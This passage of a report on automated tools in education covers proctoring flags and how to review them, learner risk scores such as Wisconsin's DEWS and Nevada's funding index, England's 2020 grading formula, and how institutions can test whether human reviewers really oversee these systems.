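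An attentive reviewer should be able to dismiss many of these flags immediately, because the recording clearly shows the face that the software failed to detect. But reviewing a flag afterwards can't undo an interruption during the exam. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022) reports that during the pandemic, Proctorio sometimes ejected Robin Pocornie, a master's student at VU Amsterdam, from an exam with messages such as "face not found" and "room too dark". The university thought an unstable internet connection was a better explanation than the colour of her skin.

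In December 2022, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights issued an interim ruling that a VU student had presented enough evidence to suspect that anti-cheating software had discriminated against her. The ruling relied on research showing that facial recognition generally works less well on darker skin, Erasmus Magazine reports. In October 2023, the institute ruled that the university had not discriminated against her by using the software but had done so in handling her complaint, according to Ad Valvas' *VU didn’t discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint*. The institute attributed the delay in dealing with the complaint to racial discrimination. The university apologised and said it would reconsider whether remote exams were wise, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all* (2023).

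VU Amsterdam's *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023) describes the final ruling as a finding about "this individual case", so it doesn't clear proctoring software in general. The ruling does show that a university can be at fault for how it treats a student who reports a problem, whatever caused the problem. Students also need to be able to reach someone during the exam who can let them back in and restore lost time.

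Kwapisz and colleagues interviewed 16 disabled students at US colleges who had official exam accommodations. Many feared that a proctor or the software would misread their behaviour, and watching themselves made it harder to concentrate on the questions. Earlier research they cite describes tools flagging students for fidgeting, toilet breaks and stimming, the repetitive movements that some neurodivergent people make. One student was thrown out of a test for magnifying the screen. Fear of being flagged can make a flag more likely, because anxiety makes some of these movements worse.

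Sixteen interviews can't show how common this is. But *Video Surveillance of Online Exam Proctoring* (Woldeab and Brothen, 2021) also found fear of wrongful flags in a survey of 237 undergraduates who had used Proctorio, so the worry isn't confined to disabled students.

### Flags that nobody opens

These calculations assume that someone reviews every flag. In May 2021, the American company ProctorU stopped selling software-only proctoring and said that reviews were largely not happening. According to ProctorU (2021), schools and testing bodies reviewed about 11% of the sessions its software flagged, and an audit at the University of Iowa found 14%. At 11%, reviewers in the worked example would open about 72 of the 650 flags.

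These figures are less reliable than they look. Times Higher Education's *AI-only proctoring risky and doesn’t work*, a piece from ProctorU, gives the 11% as a share of recorded sessions, not flagged ones. EFF, a digital rights group, describes the Iowa figure as the share of staff who analysed their results. ProctorU also had a reason to exaggerate how badly customers used its automated service, because it sells human proctoring, which is more expensive. Otherwise it had little reason to do so, since it had been selling the automated service itself.

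It is also unclear what happens to flags that nobody opens. EFF believes that instructors often punish students based on the flag alone. They may also ignore it, which disadvantages honest students if the flagged student did cheat. The Louisville study gives a reason to suspect that both happen. University records showed that the software's output was never the main evidence in a reported cheating case, and supported other evidence in only three. However, instructors told the researchers that they often used it as their main way of identifying cheats and rarely reported those cases to the college. If an instructor lowers a mark without reporting the case, the student gets no hearing at which to explain herself.

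Lack of time is the obvious explanation. ProctorU estimated that reviewing a one-hour exam for a class of 150 could take nine hours. That is under four minutes per student, so even a reviewer who spent the full nine hours would be skipping through the recordings. The staff at Twente found whole recordings so boring that they all switched to clicking on the highlights selected by the software.

### A review that could stand up to a challenge

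A defensible review starts before the exam, when the institution decides what to record. In September 2021, the Italian data protection authority fined Bocconi University in Milan €200,000 over its use of Respondus. EDRi's *No biometric surveillance for Italian students during exams* (2021) reports that the university had not properly informed students and had processed their biometric data without a legal basis. The law firm Portolano Cavallo's *The Italian Data Protection Authority fines Italian university Bocconi* adds that the authority also objected to the profiling of students. It found the university too vague about how long it would keep the data and how it protected data sent to the United States.

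In *Testing and distance learning*, Mulassano says the Italian authority accepts proctoring but not the processing of biometric data. A university that wants to rely on a recording in a misconduct case should first make sure it was allowed to record the student. It should also switch off any feature that rates how nervous a student looks, which EU law bans.

The institution should also work out who will review the flags. Reviewing the 650 flags at 20 minutes each would take about 217 hours of staff time. If the institution has only 50 hours, it should record less, raise the threshold for flagging or hold a different kind of exam. Reviewers also need a list of accommodations, so they know in advance who may stand up, read aloud or use a magnifier.

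The reviewer should watch the recording before seeing the score. At Twente, reviewers watched a whole recording only if its score was above 30. Three of the six cheaters scored 25 or less, so nobody watched their recordings in full. The reviewer needs to know where to look in a two-hour video, but the system can give her a time without showing what it detected. It can also include some moments that it didn't flag, because a reviewer who sees only clips of suspects will start looking for guilt.

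The reviewer then writes down what she saw, such as "She looked to her left eleven times in two minutes", and leaves out guesses such as "she was reading notes". If the clip shows only a student moving or thinking, the case should end there. The reviewer should finish writing this down before she looks at the score and the reason for the flag, which may point to something she missed. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, another AI tool used to confirm the suspicion would be exempt from the high-risk rules, but its report adds little if it analyses the same movements.

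Next, before accusing the student of anything, someone should ask her an open question about what was happening at a particular moment and let her watch the clip. She may have had a second monitor, a poor connection or a child in the room, or she may have a tic or an eye condition. A file with no accommodation listed doesn't rule out a disability, because some students with psychiatric or learning disabilities don't disclose them. If her explanation is plausible and nothing else contradicts it, the reviewer should accept it.

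If a case goes further, it needs evidence from outside the recording. The reviewer could compare the student's answers with those of other students, or ask her to explain how she reached them. She may struggle to explain a correct answer because she is nervous or has forgotten her reasoning, so a poor explanation isn't conclusive either. But an explanation is a different kind of evidence from a glance to the left, and an honest student has a fair chance of giving a good one.

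A panel whose members work for neither the vendor nor the instructor should make the final decision. ProctorU, a proctoring vendor, says that only the school or test provider can conclude that a student broke the rules. A vendor's reviewer doesn't know the student or the course, and the vendor has a commercial interest in showing that its product catches people. The panel should watch the recording, hear from the student, and give the suspicion score no weight as evidence. A person should also decide whether to withhold the result in the meantime, since an automatic hold may breach Article 22 of the GDPR.

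This procedure would probably clear more innocent students than a glance at the flagged moments, but nobody seems to have tested it as a whole. It would also let some cheats go, because a student who really was reading notes beside her laptop will often have a plausible explanation that the camera footage can't disprove. Missing some cheats is acceptable when three out of four students in the review queue are honest.

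### Whether to proctor remotely at all

The main argument for remote proctoring is that students behave differently when someone is watching. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* cites a study of 648 students on two online courses, where average scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower after the university introduced webcam proctoring. If cheating explains most of that drop, many students had been getting marks they didn't deserve.

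Anxiety could explain some of it. Bergmans and colleagues describe an experiment in which students without proctoring scored only 3% higher, which its researchers attributed to the stress of being watched. Another study, of about 2,000 students on 18 courses, found a correlation of 0.59 between unsupervised online scores and supervised in-person scores. The researchers concluded that cheating was either not widespread or not very effective. Both this study and the one on webcams predate today's AI models, which can answer most exam questions, so students now have much more to gain from cheating.

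None of this evidence shows that the flags are useful, because students who believe they are being watched may behave honestly even if the software can't detect anything. Most of the students at Twente did believe that proctoring would prevent cheating. Bergmans and colleagues compare the software to a placebo. They suggest live proctoring instead, in which a person watches a small group and records nothing, and expect it to deter cheating just as well. A live proctor can also ask a student to put her phone away, which is better than a misconduct case later. But live proctoring takes more staff time, and students would still find technical ways to cheat.

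Some large exam bodies no longer consider remote exams secure enough. ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams* explains that since March 2026 the accounting body has held its scheduled exams in centres, except in countries where it has no centres. The Decoder's *AI fraud forces world's largest accounting body to end online exams* reports that ACCA has more than 500,000 students and that its chief executive told the Financial Times cheating methods were outpacing the safeguards.

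The LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, moved back to test centres in August 2026. ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal* links the move to services in mainland China that had helped people cheat on the remote version.

Neither body has abolished remote exams. Krinsky explains in *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle* that candidates can still take the LSAT at home if they live more than 180 miles or three hours from a centre, or need a medical accommodation that a centre can't provide. A human proctor watches these candidates live. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *April 2026 exam booking process* also let candidates ask to sit remotely if no centre was suitable.

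The return to centres is hard on some people. PQ Magazine's *Remote exams U-turn* reports that ACCA students in Devon and Cornwall had no centre and one student faced a 280-mile round trip. ACCA's exception is for whole countries, so it doesn't help them. Even the LSAT's distance limit wouldn't help a student who lives 140 miles away, unless the journey takes more than three hours. ACCA says it will support disabled candidates in its centres, but a student who can't travel, or who manages her condition best at home, may need more than that.

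Universities have more freedom than professional bodies to change the exam itself. In *Explain Your Code* (2026), computing students submitted their code and later booked a slot in which an AI system examined them on it. Copying an answer is much less useful if you have to explain it afterwards. Staff found no violations in any of the recordings they reviewed, and students could appeal any grade to a person. But the AI system also did the grading, so a university that adopted this format would need far fewer proctoring reviews but far more checks on marks. Oral exams with a human examiner avoid this problem, though they take a lot of staff time.

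For exams that decide whether someone qualifies, a centre with human invigilators seems the best default, with live proctoring at home for people who can't reasonably get there. For most university assessment, a short oral check on a sample of submitted work is probably a better use of staff time than reviewing webcam clips. A university should keep automated flags only if it has enough reviewers to open all of them.

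## How should people check learner profiles?

A counsellor who receives a student's risk score can check whether the records behind it are correct, what they leave out, and whether the proposed action suits the student. She usually can't tell whether the score itself is right, because the student hasn't yet passed or failed. Someone has to compare many students' scores with their later results to find out, and even that comparison is hard to interpret if the college has helped the students it was worried about. Colleges can therefore reasonably use a score to offer a student help, but it is a poor basis for taking something away.

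### From old records to a red label

One of the best-documented models is Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which the state's education department ran from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) draws on nearly a decade of its data.

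The department chose to predict whether a student would finish high school within the expected four years. It then trained a model on past students whose outcomes it knew, using more than 40 facts about each student and their school, including test scores, family income, race, gender and school size. Graduation takes years to observe, so the training records were always old. For example, the model that scored eighth-graders (aged about 13) in 2020–21 was trained on students who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16.

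The model gave each student a score between 0 and 1, an estimate of the chance of graduating on time. A low score therefore meant a high risk. The department set a cut-off at 0.785 and allowed a margin of about 0.03 on either side, which produced three labels:

| Label | Score | Share of students | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Below about 0.755 | 11% | Just under 70% |
| Moderate risk | About 0.755 to 0.815 | 6% | 83% |
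| Low risk | Above about 0.815 | 83% | Nearly 97% |

Twice a year, Wisconsin schools received a list of their students with a red, yellow or green label beside each name, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023). A student with a score of 0.75 was labeled red, and one with 0.76 was labeled yellow. The state education department had chosen the cut-off partly to keep the number of students in each category manageable, so a red label reflected the state's priorities as well as the student's record.

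Almost seven in ten students labelled red graduated on time. The label was still informative, since only 3% of students labelled green didn't graduate on time. But there were so many green students that this 3% included many people. On the figures in the table, roughly half of the students who didn't graduate on time had never been labelled red, so a counsellor who looked only at the red names would have missed them.

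Colleges build placement models in the same way, using an outcome such as passing the advanced maths course. However, a college has no results for the students it kept out of that course, and their placement is the most in doubt.

### How help distorts the results

Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 students a 40% risk of dropping out. The college tutors all of them, and 25 drop out instead of 40. Anyone who compares the prediction with the result will think the model overestimated the risk. If the college trains next year's model on these students, that model will associate records like theirs with the lower dropout rate. It may then give similar students lower risk scores, and the college may stop tutoring students who would benefit from it.

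To separate the model's errors from the effects of the help, the college needs to know what happened to similar students who didn't get it. If it has 50 tutoring places for 100 eligible students, it can draw lots, which shares the places fairly and lets the college see whether the tutoring works.

### What a counsellor can check

A counsellor should first check the records behind a student's score. A student who enrolled two weeks late may appear to have missed two weeks of classes, and a mark that a teacher hasn't entered yet may count as a zero. The counsellor needs to see the data to notice such errors, and the software should recalculate the score once she corrects them. If correcting a serious error barely changes the score, she also learns that the model gave that item little weight.

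The counsellor can then add information the model lacks. For example, a student with poor attendance may have been working night shifts that have since ended. The model will also miss some students who need help, such as one with an excellent record whose father died last week. Counsellors should therefore be able to add students to the list as well as remove them.

The most useful check is whether the proposed action fits the student, because a risk score doesn't show why she is at risk. One student misses school because the bus is unreliable, another because someone is bullying her, and a third because she can't follow the lessons. All three may have the same score, but tutoring would probably help only the third. The counsellor should talk to the student to find out the reason before the school decides anything.

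When help is cheap and harmless, it makes sense to offer it if either the model flags a learner or a teacher is worried about them. This reduces the damage when a counsellor trusts the score too much or ignores it.

### What only an audit can check

A model is calibrated if the probabilities it predicts match how often the outcomes happen. For example, about 90% of the students it gives a 90% chance of graduating should graduate. DEWS wasn't well calibrated. Perdomo and colleagues compared the scores of about 215,000 eighth-graders with their later results and found that the model consistently understated their chances of graduating.

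The system was better at ranking students than at estimating their chances of graduating. Given one student who graduated on time and one who didn't, picked at random, it gave the graduate the better score about 80% of the time. The researchers call the poor calibration "benign" because schools mostly used the scores to decide whom to look at first, which depends on the ranking. That seems right for this use, but poor calibration is less benign when a counsellor sees a score of 0.35 and tells a student's parents that she will probably not finish school.

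Calibration also differed between groups. White students with a score of about 0.35 graduated on time at the same rate, 80%, as non-White students with a score of about 0.6. A school that started with the lowest scores would have reached the White students first, although the non-White students needed help just as much. The researchers found similar patterns for disabled students and for those who qualified for free or reduced-price school lunches. Successful support is unlikely to explain a gap of this size, and no counsellor could have found it by examining individual files.

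An audit needs a lot of students. Suppose a college's model assigns each of 50 students a 40% risk of failing. If the model is perfectly calibrated, 20 should fail on average, but anything from about 13 to 27 could easily happen by chance. A small college may have to combine several years of results, or pool its data with other colleges that use the same model, before it can draw conclusions about particular groups.

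Auditors also have to decide what they mean by fair treatment. In the invented example below, 40% of students labelled high-risk and 5% of those labelled low-risk drop out in both groups, so the labels mean the same thing in each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Labelled high risk | 500 | 100 |
| High-risk students who graduate | 300 | 60 |
| Low-risk students who graduate | 475 | 855 |
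| Share of graduates wrongly labelled high risk | 39% | 7% |

A student in group A who is going to graduate is almost six times as likely to get a false alarm as one in the other group. The college could bring the two rates closer by using a different cut-off for each group, but the same label would then mean different things for different students. When dropout rates differ this much, an imperfect model generally can't have both equal false alarm rates and a label that means the same thing in each group. Which of these matters more should depend on the consequences of the label. Unequal false alarms are a much bigger problem if the label keeps students out of advanced classes than if it gets them free tutoring.

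#### Race as a predictor

DEWS used race to make its predictions. Under US civil rights law, a government's use of race must be "narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest, according to Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy & Technology, quoted in The Markup (2023). Preventing dropouts may be a compelling interest, but using race to predict them is harder to justify if the labels don't help anyone graduate.

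Taking race out of the model might change less than people expect. Perdomo and colleagues found that once a model has data on a student's school and district, individual details such as race and test scores improve its predictions only slightly. Wisconsin's districts are so segregated by income and race that a school's characteristics reveal a good deal about its students. A department that drops race from its model should still keep it in the audit data, because without it nobody can check whether racial groups are treated differently.

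### Do staff act on the scores?

Wisconsin's education department defended DEWS to PBS Wisconsin as a way to use the past to predict the future, and so to change course in the present. This works only if someone acts on the predictions. Records from 2018 to 2021 show that staff in about two-thirds of districts logged on to see the scores at least once a year. That is quite high for a voluntary system, but logins don't show whether anyone acted on the scores.

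The state recommended, but did not require, that schools deal with high-risk students first. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports that schools had no prescriptive guidance on how to act on a score, and that nobody systematically recorded what they did. There is therefore no way to know how often counsellors disagreed with a label, or whether they were right. The paper also cites an argument that officials may ignore predictions entirely if the predictions incorporate social preferences the officials don't share. For example, if a state adjusts its scores to give one group higher priority, counsellors who object can go back to choosing students themselves.

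Perdomo and colleagues found a way to estimate whether the labels helped by comparing students just on either side of a cut-off. These students are almost identical, but only those on one side get the more serious label. If schools give those students more help and the help works, they should graduate at a noticeably higher rate than the students just on the other side.

Risk labels may have helped students graduate on time. A high-risk label instead of a moderate one raised the chance of doing so by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 11.6. For a moderate label instead of a low one, the estimate was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. These estimates exclude districts where staff logged on less than once a year.

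The Markup concluded that the high-risk label may not have helped students at all. The data are consistent with that, but also with a large benefit. A five-point rise in the graduation rate is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The method also can't measure the label's effect on students far below the cut-off, who needed the most help.

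Randomised trials elsewhere have found modest effects too. One assigned 73 schools in three Midwestern states, with about 38,000 students, either to adopt an early-warning system or to go without it. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly in the schools with the system. Perdomo and colleagues report no effect on suspensions or low grade averages, while *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that the same trial also led to fewer failed courses. The schools had considerable trouble putting the system into practice, so a year may have been too short. A second trial, with 41 schools over two years, had similar results.

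### Nevada's funding score

Nevada uses a machine-learning risk score in its school funding formula, and was the first US state to do so, according to *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025). Software from Infinite Campus uses about 70 facts about each pupil to predict how likely that pupil is to graduate on time. The state labels the lowest-scoring fifth "at-risk". In the 2025 fiscal year, a district received an extra $3,294 for each at-risk pupil, unless it already received money for that pupil as an English learner or a special-education pupil.

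A head teacher can correct an attendance record but can't tell how much the correction changes the score, because the weights are private. According to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, the factors include how often a parent or guardian logs on to the school's website and how many parents live at home. In its first year, the score also used gender, race and country of birth.

The Nevada Independent reports that scores run from 50 to 150 and that the money goes to pupils who score 72 or less. New America's *When Students Get Lost in the Algorithm* says the change of method cut the number of eligible pupils from 288,000 to 63,000. Educate Nevada Now (2024), a group that campaigns on school funding, accused the state of working backwards from the number of pupils it wanted to pay for. The design of the cut-off gives this some support, because if the label always goes to the lowest fifth, the number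 of at-risk pupils can't rise much even in a year when far more pupils are struggling.

The state labelled 46% of Black pupils at-risk, compared with 9% of White pupils. These shares alone can't show whether the model is biased, since the groups may face different risks. Tanner and colleagues found that the labelled pupils had much lower test scores and were more often poor, which suggests that the money reaches pupils who need it. But they assume that the score predicts graduation accurately, and evidence of need doesn't show that it does.

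The labels changed quickly. Of the 63,047 pupils who qualified in 2022–23, 47% no longer did a year later. For 27%, the reason was a change in their score, and most of the others had left the state's public schools. If the state had used enrolment in certain benefit programmes instead, only 28% would have stopped qualifying.

Educate Nevada Now's *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage* argues that the system punishes success, because pupils who improve with the extra help lose the funding for it. This must happen to some pupils, but pupils can also move out of the lowest fifth because others got worse or because a small change in their records moved them across the cutoff. Nobody has worked out how common each reason is.

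Errors in individual scores partly cancel out in a big district. In Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, the number of at-risk pupils fell by only 49 from 53,670. Washoe County's count fell by 1,833 from 5,057, and about half of that fall came from changed scores. In small Lincoln County, the number rose from 43 to 70. A head teacher can't easily hire a reading specialist for a group that may shrink by a third next year.

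Nevada is reconsidering the method. The Nevada Department of Education's *Commission on School Funding Meeting Minutes Summary* (2025) records requests to smooth yearly changes, make the cut-off adjustable, and look for a stable index that is as accurate as the score but uses fewer variables. Another option, in the Nevada Department of Education's *State Board of Education-Alternative At-Risk Review*, is to fund low-income pupils whose test results are in the lowest fifth. A simple index would probably be worth a small loss of accuracy, because a school could work out for itself why a pupil did or didn't qualify.

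### When help becomes a restriction

Suppose a model flags a seven-year-old as likely to fall behind in reading, and her school gives her extra reading sessions. The flag stays in her file. The next year, a new teacher sees it and refers her for a special-education assessment, where the assessor sees it too. She then spends half of each day in a separate class with easier books. Everyone meant to help her, and special education may be what she needs, but a score built to allocate reading sessions has now influenced what she will be taught.

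The move can also make the prediction come true. If she reads easier books for two years, she will probably be behind by the end, and an audit will count the prediction as correct. A restrictive placement can thus make a bad model look good, the opposite of the earlier example, in which tutoring made a good model look bad. Calibration is therefore weak evidence that a model is good when its labels limit what students can learn.

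Schools can delete a flag when the support it was meant for ends, and keep it out of the file that goes to a special-education assessor. The assessor should test the child's reading and watch her in class before recommending anything, and the school should set a date for reviewing the placement.

*Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) argues that dropout prediction reproduces structural injustice however accurate it is, partly because it continues a long history of stigmatising "the dropout". This objection is serious when a red label stays on a child's profile from class to class. It is weaker when a counsellor quietly offers a student a tutor, although the model still treats the risk as the student's when the cause may be her school.

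### England's exam grades in 2020

England cancelled its summer exams in 2020 because of the pandemic and used predictions in place of results. Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked schools what grade each student would most probably have achieved in each subject and how she ranked among the school's other candidates.

Ofqual then applied a fixed statistical formula with no machine learning. For A levels, the exams that decide most university places, the formula started from the grades that earlier students at the same school had achieved in the subject. It adjusted these for how well that year's group had done in previous exams compared with earlier groups. Ofqual gave out the resulting set of grades to the school's students in the order their teachers had ranked them.

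In large classes, teachers' predicted grades had no effect, and only a student's rank mattered. If the formula allowed a class of 20 one A and five Bs, the student ranked second would get a B even if her teachers had predicted an A. Teachers' grades counted in full for groups of about five or fewer, and in part for groups of up to about 15. Small groups are more common in private schools, so private-school students were more likely to keep the grades their teachers had given them.

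Ofqual had a good reason not to use the teachers' grades unchanged, since overall they were far higher than in any previous year. The formula kept the national results close to normal. But nearly 40% of the A-level grades students in England received on 13 August were lower than those their teachers had submitted, and some students lost university places. An outstanding student at a school with poor past results had little chance of a top grade. After four days of protests, Ofqual withdrew the calculated grades. Students received their teachers' grade, or the calculated one if it was higher.

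An audit of the national totals would have found little wrong with these results. Teachers could see which students had been treated unfairly, but they couldn't change the grades. Appeals dealt mainly with wrong or unrepresentative data about the school. A student couldn't show that her predicted grade was wrong, because she had never sat the exam.

### Helping schools instead of individual students

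A school's past results may justify sending it more teachers, even though they did not justify lowering an individual student's grade. Perdomo and colleagues argue that Wisconsin could have targeted help just as well without scoring individual students.

One model used only facts about schools and districts, and another also used each student's own record. Of the 11% of students ranked most at risk by the model with individual records, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% for the model without them. The test data covered about 40,000 students, so each group had around 4,400, and the model with individual records found roughly 300 more students who didn't graduate on time.

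The researchers say this difference hardly matters, but their argument assumes that help raises a student's chance of graduating by five percentage points unless the student was already almost certain to graduate. Under that assumption, the help produces about 220 extra graduates in either group. If it instead works for one in eight of the students who would otherwise fail to graduate, it produces about 215 extra graduates in the first group and 176 in the second. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth. The students chosen by school and district had better attendance and test scores, so they might respond better to help.

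Targeting by school has other advantages. It can fund things that no individual student can receive, such as smaller classes, and it doesn't label anyone. Counsellors also have less to check, and the public can understand the reasons for it. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts, which is a strong argument for starting there.

Using school averages to decide who needs help may not work as well outside Wisconsin. Wisconsin's schools are highly segregated, and the researchers warn against applying the result to places as different as New York City. Where struggling students are spread evenly across schools, a school's average is little help in finding them. A single college also can't use this approach to choose among its own students. It can give all of them cheap support, such as deadline reminders, but it still has to choose who gets something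 expensive, like weekly tutoring. A simple rule may be enough for that choice. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* suggests one as an alternative to machine learning, which is to contact anyone whose grade average falls below a set level.

Students who struggle in successful schools lose most from school-level targeting. About 10% of the students in Wisconsin's test data had less than a 90% chance of graduating according to the individual model but weren't in the school-level model's high-risk group. Perdomo and colleagues expect counsellors in successful schools to have more time for these students, because fewer of their classmates need help. That is plausible, but a state that chose this approach should check that counsellors do find them.

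## How can an institution tell real oversight from sign-off?

An institution can find out whether its reviewers make a difference by planting known errors in the work they review and having someone else re-mark a sample of the results. Asking the reviewers is much less informative. Among UK organisations that use AI, 84% say they check its outputs and only 2% report no oversight, according to research cited in *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. When the ICO looked closely at recruitment, it found much weaker checking than these figures suggest.

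The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers thought their software only supported hiring decisions, but the evidence indicated that they were using it to make those decisions. In one case study, a manager had been trained to review every candidate, but concentrated on those the software had rated green and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. A lecturer could do the same by reading the essays with high proposed marks and approving low marks, such as 45s, without reading the essays. Her averages might still look acceptable, so the university should break them down by the mark the tool proposed.

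### Six tests

| Test | Real oversight | Nominal sign-off | Record that shows the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | The reviewer can change a result or halt the system without fear of reprisal | Managers discourage changes or must approve them | Changes traced to the student's record, and managers' messages about overrides |
| Information | She sees the whole script, recording or student file, and knows the system's weak spots | She sees a score and a summary | A copy of her screen and a log of what she opened |
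| Time | Her hours are enough to examine every case | She can finish only by skimming | Hours allotted, set against the number and length of cases |
| Competence | She can judge cases accurately without the system | She has attended a webinar | Her unaided results on cases with agreed answers |
| Independence | She records her own view before seeing the output | She starts from the system's answer | Time-stamped first judgement, system output and final decision |
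| Effect on outcomes | Wrong results get corrected and right ones survive | The results would be the same without her | Planted errors caught, and errors found by blind re-marking |

An auditor who reads only job descriptions can miss whether staff are free to use their authority to override a system. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, describes a Polish employment service whose advisers could formally override a profiling system. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

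Even a competent lecturer with full authority and plenty of time may approve whatever the tool produces, so the institution has to measure her effect on outcomes directly. Regulators have begun to ask for this. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes tracking how many errors reviewers detect, testing reviewers periodically without the system, and sampling decision logs (for example, 10% of them). In *Human review*, the ICO expects a log of overrides with reasons, a documented sampling method and an acceptable error rate. Neither regulator specifies how many errors a reviewer should catch.

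*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* suggests adding experiments when a checklist gives unclear results. It also warns that an organisation could, in hindsight, defend any form of oversight as the best possible. A university should therefore decide what would count as failure before it sees any results.

### Override rates, times and agreement

If a lecturer changes only 1% of the marks a tool gives, the tool may be excellent, or she may not be checking its marks. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS points out that this could reflect trust in the tool, but that it also raises doubts about how far the officers used their own judgement.

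The override rate is more informative once the institution knows how often the tool is wrong. If blind re-marking shows that 8% of proposed marks are wrong and reviewers change only 1%, they must be missing at least seven out of eight errors. Even if they change 8%, they may be changing the wrong marks, as the reviewer of the 1,000 marks partly did. A high rate isn't reassuring either, since the EDPS considers a system that needs frequent human intervention unfit for use until it is fixed. A target for overrides would also be a mistake, because lecturers could meet it by changing marks by one point.

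Time per case can expose sign-off, but it is weak evidence of real oversight. Eighteen seconds is too short to read an essay, but ten minutes shows only that the essay was open that long. The hours a department allots for review are harder to fake. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff had to check automated debt notices under targets that rewarded volume, and the EDPS reports that many processed the notices without proper review. Examiners face similar time pressure in ordinary marking. In Ofqual's *Survey of examiners on quality of marking in GCSEs and A levels*, they named finishing in the time available as the main challenge, particularly if they also taught full-time.

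A reviewer's agreement with a tool's mark means little if she saw that mark first, since it may have influenced her own. Ofqual's *Exam marking* (2018) describes a similar effect between people, saying that team leaders who review marks an examiner has already given are more likely to agree with them, although it cites no study. If a supplier advertises that lecturers accept 97% of its tool's marks, this influence may explain the figure more than the tool's accuracy does.

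### Planting known errors

Exam boards already test their examiners with planted answers, a method called seeding. Before marking starts, senior examiners choose some students' answers and agree a "definitive" mark for each. They might allow a tolerance of one mark on an eight-mark answer, so an examiner can give five, six or seven if the definitive mark is six. Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) explains that the boards mix these answers into ordinary marking at random, without telling the examiner which they are. An examiner whose marks are far from the definitive ones may have to stop for retraining, and the board may recheck her earlier marking.

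The test doesn't cause students to lose marks, because the definitive mark counts towards their result instead of the tested examiner's mark (*Marking consistency metrics*, 2016).

Seeding normally tests whether an examiner can mark, so a university that wants to test whether she can oversee a tool has to attach a wrong proposed mark to the script. For example, the software could propose 64 for an essay that two senior markers agree deserves 52. The examiner catches the error if her final mark is within five marks of 52. Some test scripts should have correct proposed marks, because otherwise an examiner who changed every mark could get a perfect score.

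The planted errors should resemble the ones the tool makes, such as a middling mark for a very good or very bad essay. A zero for a good essay is too easy to spot. For proctoring, the university could plant recordings of volunteers who fidget but don't cheat. A risk score has no known right answer, but the college can give an invented student a false attendance record and see whether the tutor notices before she acts on the score.

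#### What 42 out of 60 shows

Suppose a reviewer catches 42 of 60 planted errors, a catch rate of 70%. She might have caught more or fewer with a different 60 scripts. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, uses her catch rate p, the number of planted errors n, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

These numbers give (0.732 ± 0.120) ÷ 1.064, or about 57% to 80%. If the university requires a catch rate of 60%, it can't yet be confident that she meets it. Planting four times as many errors would roughly halve the width of the interval, but she would have 180 more scripts to read. With only ten planted errors, catching seven would be consistent with a catch rate of about 40% to 89%, so a university shouldn't rank its lecturers on a test that short.

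People may also be more alert when they expect a test. Airport screening software uses this effect by adding fictional threats to X-ray images and immediately showing the screener whether she spotted them. The EDPS recommends this as a way to keep people attentive. A university that plants errors for only one term may therefore measure a higher catch rate than its reviewers usually achieve.

The ICO suggests a harsher test, in which a reviewer who disagrees with the AI receives deliberately misleading information. A lecturer might lower the AI's mark from 64 to 52, then read a plausible but false defence of the 64. This would show whether she sticks to a sound judgement under pressure, but it should be run in training, where it can't affect a student's mark.

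### Re-marking without seeing the first mark

Besides testing reviewers with planted errors, the university can use blind re-marking to check the marks that students are about to receive. Lecturers re-mark a random sample of reviewed scripts without seeing the tool's mark or the reviewer's.

An institution first has to define a serious error, because two careful markers often differ by several marks. It could count a mark as a serious error if two people who each marked the script blind both gave it at least 15 marks more, or both gave it at least 15 fewer. A failing essay that got a comfortable pass could meet this definition. A First that got 63 might not, so the institution should also compare the spread of the reviewed marks with the spread of the blind ones. If the reviewed marks cluster around 60 and the blind ones don't, the reviewers have probably failed to correct the tool's tendency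 to bunch marks together.

Suppose the university re-marks 300 scripts and finds no serious error. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The university can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of scripts gives roughly the same limit, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

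In a batch of 6,000 scripts, an error rate just below 1% could still mean nearly 60 students with seriously wrong marks. If only 40 of the 300 scripts came from second-language writers, finding no serious errors among those 40 would rule out only error rates above about 7% for that group. These limits hold only if the blind markers recognise every serious error. If they miss a fifth, the limit for the whole batch rises to about 1.25%.

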